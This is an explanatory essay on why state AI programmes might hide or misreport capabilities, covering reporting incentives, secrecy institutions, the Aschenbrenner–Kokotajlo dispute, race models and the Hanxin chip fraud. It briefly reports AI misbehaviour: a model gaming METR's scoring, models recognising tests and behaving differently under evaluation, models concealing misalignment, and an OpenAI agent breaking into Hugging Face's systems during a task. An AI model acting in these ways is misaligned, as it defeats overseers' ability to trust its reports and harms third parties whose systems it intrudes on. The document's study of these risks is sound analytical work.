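# Why a government AI programme might hide or misreport what its systems can do, and the safeguards against it

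## What counts as misreporting, and why a state AI programme might do it

A government AI programme is work on artificial intelligence in which the state decides what gets built and who learns about it. The staff may be civil servants, soldiers or a contractor's employees. Governments have paid for AI research since the 1950s, much of it done openly and in universities. The most capable current systems, known as frontier models, can find flaws in software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. A state that developed such a system in private would hold most of the evidence about what the system could do and how it failed, so everyone else would depend on the state's account.

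Misreporting means giving an overseer, the public or another state a false impression of a system. An official can do this, even unintentionally, through a false statement, an omission or a flattering choice of measure. A partial account misleads when the listener takes it to be complete. Openly refusing to answer is not misreporting, because the listener knows that something is missing and can press for it or assume the worst.

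### What governments do with AI now

There is no public evidence that any state is training its own frontier model. Governments buy these models from companies, run them on their own networks and test them. They also subsidise the companies.

The Pentagon's main AI office is an example. It was called the Chief Digital and AI Office until the autumn of 2026, and is now the Super Intelligence Office because President Trump ordered federal agencies in September to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The office supplies AI tools to the armed forces, above all the Maven Smart System, a platform for command and battlefield intelligence built by the company Palantir. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that the office's redesigned website names only its head and his deputy, where earlier versions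 had listed other positions and officials. Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who runs Maven. This is fairly mild withholding, since a reader can see that an office of that size must have more than two senior people. But it removes an easy way for Congress and the soldiers who use the software to find out who is responsible for it.

The intelligence agencies' plans were leaked. In May 2026 the New York Times, citing unnamed current and former officials, reported that the White House had approved a secret $9 billion request for AI chips (reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*, 2026). Congress had not yet approved the money, but the administration was already moving $800 million from other uses to get computing capacity sooner. The plan would equip the separate data centres that serve classified networks with Nvidia's Grace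 Blackwell chips, which the newest versions of ChatGPT need. Without them, the officials said, the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, could not test or use those versions on classified systems.

If the officials were right, the agencies lacked the hardware to run the latest commercial models properly, so they are unlikely to have been secretly training better ones on the same networks. But the only evidence is what a few anonymous people told reporters while a budget request was pending.

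Other federal AI work also relies on companies. A presidential directive of June 2026 called for deeper partnerships between the security agencies and AI developers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, has said that his agency wants access to every model on the market, but he did not name the models it already uses (Defense One, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The agency also has a central part in a classified review of new frontier models. The Department of Energy runs the Genesis Mission, in which its 17 national laboratories use AI to speed up scientific research. According to *Who’s Going to Pay for the AI Boom?*, from the investment newsletter Banyan Hill, partners have committed more than $800 million in computing power, models and other support.

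The Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced on 4 October 2026, coordinates all this (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that it will not work as a laboratory, despite its name. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it, so the official who leads the government's thinking about AI risk also oversees the spy agencies that want the models. The force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to report. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes a planned system through which AI companies would warn the government early of breaches, hacks and attempts to defeat a model's safeguards. The White House has released little detail about the force itself, according to Hindustan Times.

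In China, too, companies build the leading models. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) lists Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. The state provides money and direction. Economists estimate that state-guided funds put more than $184 billion into Chinese AI firms between 2000 and 2023, according to a New York Times report cited in *Σι Τζινπίνγκ*, from the Greek news site enikos.gr. Wang, in *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, adds that Beijing has since launched dedicated national AI funds and committed hundreds of billions of yuan. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) goes further, calling the release of Chinese models with open weights (numerical settings that anyone can download and run) a deliberate state strategy to make other countries dependent. The committee has an interest in a stark conclusion,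 but few people dispute the state's financial role.

Funding a company falls short of deciding what it builds and whom it tells, so these firms are not government programmes in the sense given above. Beijing could quickly turn them into such programmes. For now, they tend to publish their models, so foreigners can test them for themselves.

### The proposal for a state AGI project

The best-known plan for a true government programme at the frontier of AI came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a twelve-member panel that Congress created in 2000 to study the security implications of trade with China. Its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all twelve members voted for, made 32 recommendations. The first was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term more commonly covers any system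 that matches people at nearly all mental work, but the commissioners defined it more narrowly, as systems that are at least as good as people across all cognitive domains and would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task.

They spelled out two measures. Congress would give the executive branch authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The Secretary of Defense would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in American defence procurement, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first. These measures are meant to speed up the work and don't provide for an audit of the results.

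Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, told Axios that the work would have to be done through contracts with AI companies, and noted that the original Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had also relied on industry. The government would therefore give the orders and control the information in such a programme, while many of the scientists might keep their present employers. Kuiken wanted to move quickly because he thought that if China reached AGI first, the United States would be at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage" (The Washington Times, 2024).

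Officials have since taken up the comparison. In February 2025 Chris Wright, the Secretary of Energy, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, published in War on the Rocks, cites his remark and criticises the whole analogy. There is no public evidence that Congress has set up the programme. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) was still arguing in October 2026 that the state should take over the firms, which would make sense only if they were still private.

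### Misleading without a false number

An official can mislead people thoroughly using only correct numbers, so it would be a mistake to think of misreporting mainly as forging test results. Two public measurements from 2026 show how much choice an official has in what to report.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, in the hours a skilled person would need. It calls this the model's "time horizon". In June 2026 it published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated in some runs by satisfying the scoring without doing the task as set. The model's time horizon is 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how one scores those runs. METR warned that the results were not robust.

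An agency that wanted to calm a legislature could report only the 11.3 hours, and one that wanted a bigger budget could report only the 270. Either figure would pass a fact-check, but a legislator who saw only one would misunderstand the system and miss the cheating, which is arguably the evaluation's most important finding.

The second measurement depends on the software around the model. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs AI benchmarks, maintains a set of interactive puzzles called ARC-AGI-3, all of which people can solve. To attempt them, a model needs a "harness", a program that shows it the puzzle, passes on its moves and manages what it can remember of earlier steps. In September 2026 ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses on the same day. The model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which ARC Prize uses for every developer's models, and 99.9% with one that uses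 memory features that OpenAI designed.

ARC Prize uses the 62.7% score to compare different developers' models, and it is the right score for that purpose. The higher score matters more for judging danger, because a determined user would build or borrow the better harness. A programme that reported only the standard score to a safety overseer would be following accepted practice but would still understate what its system can do.

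Words can mislead people about what a system can do, just as numbers can. Researchers usually keep "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems well beyond human ability, and Vincent points out that the government's new term marks no technical milestone. Someone who reads of a Super Intelligence Office and knows nothing of the September order could easily suppose that the Pentagon has a superintelligent system.

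An AI system may also behave differently because it is being tested, a difficulty with no close parallel in older weapons or machines. Models learn from text that includes descriptions of AI evaluations, and test questions tend to be recognisable by their tidy instructions and artificial stakes. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. Shown one of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for people. The models dated from early 2025, and far more capable ones have followed.

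Recognising a test is harmless in itself, but a model that does so may behave better, or perform worse, than it would in real use. The programme's staff would then give a false account of the model in good faith, and the threat of punishment could not deter them because they would not know the account was false. The House Committee on Homeland Security raises a related concern, warning that the behaviour and security properties of Chinese models may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations do not detect, though this problem is not specific to Chinese models.

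### Four audiences and what they want to hear

A programme reports to its superiors, the legislature, the public and, willingly or not, rival states. The temptation to misreport varies with the audience and the subject. An official can exaggerate what a system does and play down how it misbehaves in the same briefing.

Superiors control careers and deadlines, so a manager who has promised results will be inclined to overstate progress, and one whose chief dislikes bad news will be inclined to understate danger. CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) reports that the American president puts outpacing China and preserving economic gains above growing public concern about AI, that he has called fears of the technology a "hoax", and that the Super Intelligence Force answers to him and his chief of staff. Officials on the force therefore have a motive to soften a warning, though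 it is unknown whether any has done so. Staff may also be tempted to understate capability when a strong result would have unwelcome consequences. If a rule requires a pause once a system can break into well-defended networks, they have a reason to find that it cannot quite do so yet.

Legislatures control agencies' funding and set their legal limits, and both powers can give agencies a reason to misreport what their AI can do. Agencies are usually expected to overstate their successes to win funds, but they can also win funds by appearing weak. The officials who described the chip shortage in The Philadelphia Inquirer said that American spies had fallen behind, at a time when Congress had $9 billion to approve. They may have been entirely right, but they also had an interest in making the gap look large, and a White House spokesman attacked the account as selectively sourced. An agency that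 fears hearings or new restrictions, for example on using AI to search Americans' communications, also benefits from describing its tools as modest.

A government might understate what its AI systems can do to avoid alarming the public or provoking resistance. Data centres have already become an issue in the 2026 midterm elections. It might also overstate their abilities to gain prestige or reassure people. In a September post quoted in Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026), Trump wrote that the United States was leading China "and all others". A government may also exaggerate how well its safeguards work so that citizens accept the technology in hospitals, policing or war.

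Rival states are the audience that governments have been deceiving the longest. A government that is ahead may hide its lead so that rivals do not speed up, steal the model or attack the data centre. A government that is behind may bluff to deter an attack or gain weight in a negotiation. But rivals discount what they hear. Researchers at Chinese laboratories told Mint that they trail American laboratories by months or more, and Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that various evaluations over the past year agree. Yet she finds that Americans still ask whether China has some secret advantage that the tests miss. Kuiken similarly told Axios that his fellow commissioners should assume China could surprise them at any time and should not count on the intelligence agencies for warning.

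Kuiken treats this worry as a reason to hurry. Qian sees it as an anxiety that makes people overreact to selective evidence. Either way, when one side is secretive, even its truthful admissions of weakness are less credible, because the other side cannot check them.

Each of the four audiences can also hear what the others are told. A boast meant to deter Beijing will frighten voters at home, and a modest account meant for voters may encourage a rival to try to catch up. Closed briefings remove that constraint, since officials can tell each audience something different with little risk that the audiences will compare what they heard.

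### When hiding pays

A simple model helps to sort out these motives. Let B be the benefit of hiding a fact, p the chance that someone exposes it, and L the loss that follows exposure. An official who weighs only these things will hide the fact when

B > p × L

or, put another way, when p is smaller than B ÷ L.

As an illustration, if B = 100 and L = 400 in any unit, the threshold is 100 ÷ 400 = 0.25. If the chance of exposure is 0.5, the expected loss is 200, and hiding leaves the official 100 worse off on average. If the chance is 0.1 for the same official and the same penalty, the expected loss is 40, and hiding leaves the official 60 better off on average.

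Secrecy lowers p, the chance of exposure. Suppose that each person who knows the fact has a 1% chance of revealing it, independently of the others. With n such people, the chance that at least one reveals it is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 0.5 for 70 people and 0.1 for 10. Restricting the fact to a smaller circle can therefore turn hiding it from a losing choice into a winning one. In this example, the change comes at about 29 people. In practice, colleagues influence one another, and a small circle may consist of the people most loyal to the project.

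The model leaves out several things that matter in practice. Exposure may cancel the benefit as well as bring the penalty, in which case the threshold in the example falls from 0.25 to 0.2. The risk of exposure also builds up over time, so a 10% chance each year becomes about 27% over three years. But the official who gains from hiding something may have moved to another post by then, leaving the loss to a successor. Secrecy can also shrink L, because a falsehood revealed only to a closed committee brings a smaller penalty than one reported on the front page. B depends partly on how superiors treat honesty, and it rises if they punish people for reporting bad news.

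### Secrecy rules and the people who can check

In the United States, the size of p depends largely on a handful of rules and institutions.

Classification legally restricts information to people with a security clearance, who face prosecution if they disclose it. President Obama's 2009 order barred officials from classifying information to conceal lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment, but the officials who apply such a rule are often the ones disclosure would embarrass. A compartment narrows access further, to named people who need the information for their work. This protects against spies, but it also means that a cleared scientist in the next office may not know that a test went wrong.

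Inspectors general investigate an agency from inside it and report both to its head and to Congress. They can see secret files, but the president can dismiss them. The Secretary of Defense can also halt some of their inquiries on national security grounds if he tells Congress why. The Government Accountability Office audits federal programmes for Congress from outside the agencies. Some of its auditors hold clearances, but intelligence agencies have long resisted letting it examine their core work.

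The House and Senate each have an intelligence committee whose members hear classified briefings. By law, the intelligence agencies must keep these committees "fully and currently informed". But the committees' small staffs depend heavily on what the agencies choose to explain, and a member who spots a problem usually cannot describe it in public. Military programmes such as Maven answer mainly to the armed services committees.

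The Freedom of Information Act of 1966 lets anyone request federal records, but agencies may withhold properly classified material. If even the existence of a record is secret, they may decline to confirm or deny that they have it. A citizen who asked about a compartmented AI programme would probably get that answer whether or not the programme existed.

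## The dispute over building advanced AI in secret

Two former OpenAI researchers hold the best-known opposing views on whether anyone should build advanced AI in secret. Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks only a tightly secured government project could keep it safe. Daniel Kokotajlo thinks secrecy would leave too few people able to notice a dangerous mistake. Both expect AGI within years, fear losing control of it, and argue from the example of the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb.

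### Aschenbrenner's case for "The Project"

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024. He says he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document and the company treated this as a leak, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. He then started an investment fund for AGI and published a 165-page essay series, *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicts that the United States will have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

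Aschenbrenner first argues that AI companies are start-ups with poor security, so a rival state could steal their methods and their models' weights. Stealing the weights amounts to stealing the system. If China's intelligence service made this its first priority, a private company probably could not stop it. Adequate protection would require help from the American intelligence agencies and intrusive measures. Researchers would undergo extreme vetting and constant monitoring, work in a SCIF (a room built to protect classified information from eavesdroppers) and have less freedom to leave. Aschenbrenner thinks that security alone is almost enough to justify a government project.

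Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), quotes his warning from the series that American laboratories would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) within 12 to 24 months. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to secure such a programme, goes further and calls all the leading laboratories "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", though outsiders cannot check this claim.

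Theft matters to him partly because it could erase a country's lead during the "intelligence explosion" he expects, in which AI systems take over AI research and make a decade's progress in a year. A country some months ahead could pause partway through to check whether it still controlled its systems. If its rival were level, or had stolen the weights, pausing would mean losing. Competing companies would have to coordinate before any of them could pause without falling behind, and he doubts that all of them would. A single project would have enough of a lead to pause and someone with the authority to order it.

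He also asks who should command such a system. A chief executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. Courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained armed power for centuries, he argues, while the special governance arrangements of AI laboratories "collapsed the first time they were tested". (He presumably means the failed attempt by OpenAI's board to remove Sam Altman in 2023.)

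Aschenbrenner calls his main claim a prediction, not a recommendation. Governments ignore a threat until it is close and then move all at once, as they did with Covid in March 2020. The Manhattan Project also began slowly. After Einstein's letter of 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi got $6,000, and the full effort started only in December 1941. A frightening demonstration of AI could prompt a similarly sudden response. He imagines the laboratories merging more or less voluntarily and having a relationship with the government like Boeing's with the Pentagon, which would not require formal nationalisation.

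He does not want to hide the project from elected politicians. In a footnote he notes that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, says the country probably should not repeat this, and suggests Senate confirmation for the key officials. So the secrecy he proposes would cover weights, methods and sites, but not the project's existence. However, he gives no procedure for outsiders to test the project's claims about its own safety, and he admits that almost nobody has worked out how the checks and balances would function.

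### Kokotajlo's case against secrecy

Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*. In April 2025 he published *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, which does not mention Aschenbrenner but takes up the same question. He expects the leaders of any AGI project, corporate or governmental, to hide what they have because they would fear a public backlash and competitors speeding up. Privately, they would also fear being shut down. He says the Manhattan Project's leaders hid it from Congress partly because they thought Congress might cut off the money.

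He guessed that developers typically announced a frontier capability about 3 to 9 months after it first existed. Leaders would try to lengthen that delay while using the hidden system to build stronger ones, and they would need fewer staff because the AI would do much of the research. The public would assume that the last announced model was the best in existence, and leaving them with that belief is misreporting by omission.

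Kokotajlo expects that only a few dozen people would assess whether the newest systems were trustworthy. A similarly small group of company leaders and people from the executive branch would read their reports and decide which worries to act on. The White House would hesitate to bring in outside scientists because each one might leak.

He doubts that the president's involvement would be much of a check. Even project leaders acting in bad faith would want to tell the president early, because a president who first heard of the project from a whistleblower might close it. A president who had already agreed to protect the project from China would be more likely to see the whistleblower as a traitor. This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's chain of command, which depends on the people at the top wanting to hear bad news.

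The technical part of the argument concerns alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intended. Most alignment failures are ordinary faults that engineers can see and fix. In others, the system tries to hide the failure, and once systems are more capable than their makers, a single such failure could be catastrophic. Insiders might have to decide whether a well-behaved model was only pretending, or whether to spend time and money on a redesign that would make its reasoning easier to read. They would also have a motive to believe that they had not taken enormous risks. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely outcome is a misaligned system that the people in charge sincerely describe as safe.

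That is a forecast, and nobody has data on it. An incident in July 2026 supports a narrower point, that a developer's own monitoring can miss something an outsider detects. An OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to complete a task. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Banks (2026), OpenAI did not realise that its agent was responsible until several days after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion. The incident does not show that outside reviewers would have predicted the break-in from a safety document.

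He proposes keeping the weights secure while being open about most of the rest. Developers would publish their best internal test scores and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to models in internal use. They would also publish a "safety case", a written argument with evidence that a system is safe enough, and leave their employees free to criticise it. He thinks this could put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower on the problem, though he is surer of the danger than of any particular policy. Some of these ideas have reached Congress. According to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*, a bill called the Frontier Act would make larger developers publish quarterly assessments of catastrophic risks from the models they use internally.

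### What has happened to the gap

For about a year, the gap between internal and public models did not matter much. *Model access for third-parties*, a July 2026 post, says that until that spring outside researchers lost little by using a public model a few weeks older than the internal one.

In 2026 the strongest models stopped reaching the public on the usual schedule. In April Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the model about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber ability. Epoch also notes that the name refers to both an early internal checkpoint and the much stronger version that partners received, so a true statement about "Mythos Preview" could mislead readers. On 12 June the Department of Commerce directed Anthropic to suspend all access to another model, Fable 5, according to a letter released by the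 Office of Senator Warner (2026). *Model access for third-parties* reported that in late June the public could not buy the most powerful internal models at any price. It forecast a release within weeks, and lags of 3 to 6 months after that.

This only partly supports Kokotajlo's estimate. He was estimating the time between a capability's development and its announcement, whereas Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and openly withheld it. The time between announcement and general access grew in 2026, and government orders caused some of the delay. Outsiders cannot measure the gap Kokotajlo was estimating, because they cannot date a capability they have not heard of.

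A lag of fixed length may also matter more as progress speeds up. The July post cites an AI Futures forecast of how much the best internal system would accelerate software research. The forecast speed-up for June 2028 is 2.8 times, compared with about 2 for a system three months older. For February 2029 the figures are 84 and 9, and for May 2029 they are 1,700 and 84. The author thinks these figures exaggerate the disadvantage to outsiders, and the forecast itself is speculative. But if research accelerates at all like this, three months of secrecy in 2029 would conceal far more progress than three months did in 2025.

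Outsiders may also get a weaker version of a model than insiders use. In the discussion under the post, one participant said that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, did not have access to a version of Fable 5 without the strict filters on AI research tasks. METR did receive GPT-5.6 Sol with its safeguards removed and said so publicly. Another participant wrote that, to his knowledge, METR had not disclosed how much access it had to models it had not published evaluations of. An overseer who relies on an outside evaluator needs to know which version the evaluator tested.

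### One Western project or several

Aschenbrenner's plan would merge the leading Western laboratories. Researchers at Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, examined that step in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). Their best guess was that merging the laboratories would probably do more harm than good. They called their note rough, but thought nobody should be very confident that it would help.

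A merger would end most racing between Western companies. But regulation might also end much of it, and competition helps safety because companies examine one another's products and publish safety research to look responsible. The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling chips might lengthen the American lead and leave more time for caution. However, China might centralise in response, and pausing the project would be awkward if politicians had justified it as a way to beat China.

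Forethought found security arguments both for and against a single project. A single project would give spies fewer systems to attack and would have government protection, but it would also be a more attractive target and might be attacked earlier. The government could instead require strict security at several companies, or provide that security itself.

The researchers worried most about concentrated power. Merging rival laboratories into a single project would remove competitors that have the expertise to recognise a false claim and a reason to expose it. The project's designers could include checks and balances, but these would exist only as policy, and the researchers asked what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring them. Their conclusion rests partly on their view that misaligned AI is less than 10% likely to cause disaster. Someone who thinks disaster is much more likely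 might accept more concentrated power in exchange for a chance to slow development.

They also rejected the claim that centralisation is inevitable. If AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, a second project could still cover its costs, and governments can get involved through contracts. The June order on Fable 5 illustrates the point, since the government stopped access to a model it neither built nor owned.

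Others object to the nuclear comparison itself. When the congressional commission proposed its AGI programme in 2024, the policy writer Dean Ball asked in Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered* whether a "Manhattan Project" for electricity or computers would sound wise. He also asked whether the military would ever release AGI to the public, which the commission had not addressed.

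*Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) proposed the Apollo programme as a better model. Martell was the first head of the Pentagon AI office that is now the Super Intelligence Office. He and Chessen estimate that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each cost about 0.4% of national output a year, or some $100 billion today. But the Manhattan Project was a secret military effort with one purpose, while Apollo was civilian and public and produced technology that companies could use. They fear that secrecy would make the public distrust AI. They think nuclear power lost the public's trust because it was associated with weapons, although by their count it has killed only 11 people in the United States in 70 years.

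Chessen and Martell's open alternative would pay for safety research, for civilian uses such as health care and teaching, and for technical approaches that companies neglect. It would still keep some secrets, because it would guard expensive models against theft. Chessen and Martell do not say who would decide whether an embarrassing safety result should also be kept secret.

### A model of the race

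Kokotajlo once thought that openness about AGI was dangerous because it would intensify the race. A mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI and Society* in 2016) offers some support for his old view. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins.

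The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A large μ means skill affects who wins more than risk-taking does.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone. They did so under three information conditions, and in each the winner's safety has a simple formula, capped at 1:

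- No information (teams know nobody's capability, not even their own): s = μ ÷ (e × n)
- Private information (each team knows only its own capability, x): s = x ÷ (e × n − e + 1)
- Public information (everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ): s = Δ ÷ e

With no information, a team that reduces its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε ÷ μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. It also raises the risk by ε in the 1 ÷ n of cases where it would have won anyway. The formula gives the point where the gain and loss balance.

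In an example with two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, chance gives one team a capability of 1.5 and the other 1.2.

| What teams know | Winner's safety (1.5 against 1.2) | Risk of disaster in this race | Average risk over all possible races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 0% | 0% |
| Own capability | 0.75 | 25% | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 0.30 | 70% | 42% |

Public information is harmful here because the race is close. The weaker team sees that it is behind and, at full enmity, gains nothing by letting the other win. It would drop nearly all precautions to get ahead, which would bring its score close to 1.2. The stronger team knows this, so it cuts its own safety to 0.3 to keep its score at 1.2. Public information has the opposite effect in a lopsided race. With capabilities of 1.9 and 0.4, the leader can be completely safe and still win if it knows how weak its rival is, but it would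 accept a 5% risk if it didn't know. Close races are common enough to make public information worse on average.

In this model, a secret project corresponds to private information, and secrecy between bitter rivals cuts the average risk from 42% to 33%. Reducing enmity helps more, since lowering e to 0.5 cuts the average risk to 23% even with public information. The paper notes that secrecy can get in the way of building trust, and a state that hid its progress might lose more from added hostility than it gained from keeping its rival uninformed. Secrecy can also raise the risk. With e and μ both at 0.5, the risk is 78% with private information and 67% with public information. Adding a third team to the original example raises the risk with public information from 42% to 53%, which favours merging teams.

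Two assumptions limit how far the model applies to government secrecy. In the model, each team knows exactly how safe its system is, whereas Kokotajlo expects a closed project to get this wrong. Each team also chooses only once, so no team can respond to what a rival does.

Relaxing the second assumption can change the answer. In a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms decide over time how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), their result is that hidden capabilities make a careful pace harder to sustain, probably because long-term restraint depends on each side being able to see that the other is holding back. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) adds a delay between internal and deployed capability, but it assumes that an AI model creates risk only after deployment, which is hard to accept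 given the break-in at Hugging Face.

Other successors changed who suffers and who shares the prize. In *To regulate or not* (2019), reckless developers move faster but may suffer a setback that destroys only their own gains, and *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a similar game over many rounds. A setback limited to the developer fits a failed product better than a catastrophe that reaches everyone. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) reuses the three information conditions and adds a pledge by firms to share extreme profits. The pledge has much the same effect as lower enmity, because a firm that would get part of the prize even if it lost has less reason to take risks.

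There is some evidence from an experiment with people as well as from mathematical models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind drove them towards the unsafe choice. A public scoreboard lets competitors see that they are behind, but they can also fear being behind when progress is secret, as American suspicions of a hidden Chinese advantage show.

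### What silence protects, and from whom

Both men want to keep the weights secure, so they disagree about the value of hiding everything else. The evidence on copying is mixed. Toner (2026) told the Senate in April 2026 that there was strong evidence that Chinese companies use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, to extract abilities from American systems. She added that distillation was far from the only factor in the competition. A company can distil only a model that it can query, so keeping a model off the market protects it from distillation. Once the developer has cut off access, hiding the model's existence adds little further protection.

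Secrecy might keep rivals from learning what is possible. In the replies to *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* on GreaterWrong, a discussion site, one critic argued that publishing internal scores and letting employees talk would help other companies find the right research and raise money for it. Another participant answered that people in the industry and its investors mostly know what is going on already. The public, lacking a credible source, can dismiss the same news as hype.

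Kokotajlo makes the same point about states. The Manhattan Project stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union, and he expects Chinese intelligence to learn of an American AGI project whether or not Americans do. Rivals would race about as hard as they could in any case. The known gaps between competitors are small. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The AI Futures Project has put the lead among the top American companies at 0 to 2 months. These figures don't show how rivals keep up, and comparing released models cannot show how far ahead an unreleased one is.

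Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner both believe that China is spying on the AI laboratories, but they draw opposite conclusions. If spies are already inside, staying silent today mainly deceives the public at home, as Kokotajlo says. Aschenbrenner would reply that the spying is why the government must take over security. His answer works only if the government can keep the spies out, and the Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent, because Soviet spies penetrated it despite its military guards and strict compartmentalisation.

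They also differ on whether a project can publish its safety findings without giving away how to build the system. Kokotajlo thinks a safety case would mostly tell China things it already knew or that would not help it go faster. This is plausible for a count of incidents or an admission that a model cheated on its tests, but less so for a detailed account of why the model cheated, which might reveal how its developers trained it. Aschenbrenner regarded the document he showed to outside experts as safety research, while OpenAI considered sharing it a leak.

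Monitored access partly avoids this, because outside researchers can look for problems themselves without receiving the weights or training methods. The critic on GreaterWrong came to accept that developers could monitor such access well, especially if each researcher could run only a limited amount of text through the model and people checked a small sample of it. He still worried that disclosure rules might hurt careful developers more than reckless ones, since a company that spends heavily on security probably has more secrets that haven't already leaked.

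## China's fake Hanxin chip

The Hanxin affair shows that a state programme can be dishonest even when it works in public, although Kokotajlo's argument might suggest otherwise. In February 2003 Chen Jin, a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, announced that his team had designed an advanced computer chip, and officials and newspapers celebrated it as a national breakthrough. Nearly three years passed before someone anonymously accused him online of faking it.

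Hanxin, which means "China chip", was supposed to be a digital signal processor, a chip that handles sound, pictures and other data streams in phones and cameras. No Chinese company had had much success with these chips, and the government was pressing scientists to produce one quickly, according to industry officials quoted in China Daily's *Chip scandal hurts high-tech push* (2006).

### What Chen showed

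Cao Cong (2008), a researcher on Chinese science at the State University of New York, gives the fullest account of the affair in a Chinese-language essay. Chen had a doctorate in computer engineering from the University of Texas, but he had specialised in testing chips rather than designing them. He joined the university in May 2000 with a CV that claimed nearly ten years' experience in chip development and a post as a design manager at Motorola. Cao thinks anyone with a little expertise could have seen through it. The university did not ask for the 14 papers Chen had listed, and put him to work on a signal processor under the 863 Programme, a state fund for high technology.

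In August 2002 Chen bought ten Motorola DSP56858 chips through his brother in the United States, and they arrived in October. He had labourers sand off the word "MOTOROLA" and a packaging company print the Hanxin name in its place. He then built a demonstration system that played MP3 files. He also collected false papers stating that Chinese organisations had designed, manufactured, packaged and tested the chip.

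The Shanghai government's information office hosted the launch on 26 February 2003, and officials from the city and the Ministry of Information Industry attended. Chen claimed the chip could run 200 million instructions per second. A panel of experts certified that it was the first of its kind in China and met advanced international standards. Chen's company, then about two months old, announced orders for more than a million chips.

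Cao took these details from the Chinese press, mainly from an investigation by the newspaper 21st Century Business Herald. The Christian Science Monitor's *Research fraud rampant in China* reports that the university identified the chip as a Motorola DSP 56800E. This matches Cao's account, because the 56800E is the processor core inside the DSP56858. But the Monitor also describes the object displayed at the launch as a painted piece of metal, which could not have played music. It may have been a prop for the cameras.

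### Why the panel certified it

According to Xinhua's *Dean sacked for chip research fraud* (2006), the official inquiry found that Chen had cheated the appraisal teams sent by the government, the university, the city and the ministries that paid for the work. Cao agrees that Chen got well-known specialists to produce a false appraisal, but writes that some of them in effect helped him. The New York Times' *In a Scientist's Fall, China Feels Robbed of Glory* reported in May 2006 that nobody yet knew how he had convinced so many experts.

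A good demonstration could have fooled even an honest panel, because the chip was a working Motorola signal processor. The lie was about who had designed it, and the experts could not check that by watching it play music. Cao names two checks that would have exposed the lie. The panel could have measured the chip and compared the results with the specifications of existing products, which would have pointed to Motorola. It could also have asked which factory made the chip and which products would use the million that customers had supposedly ordered.

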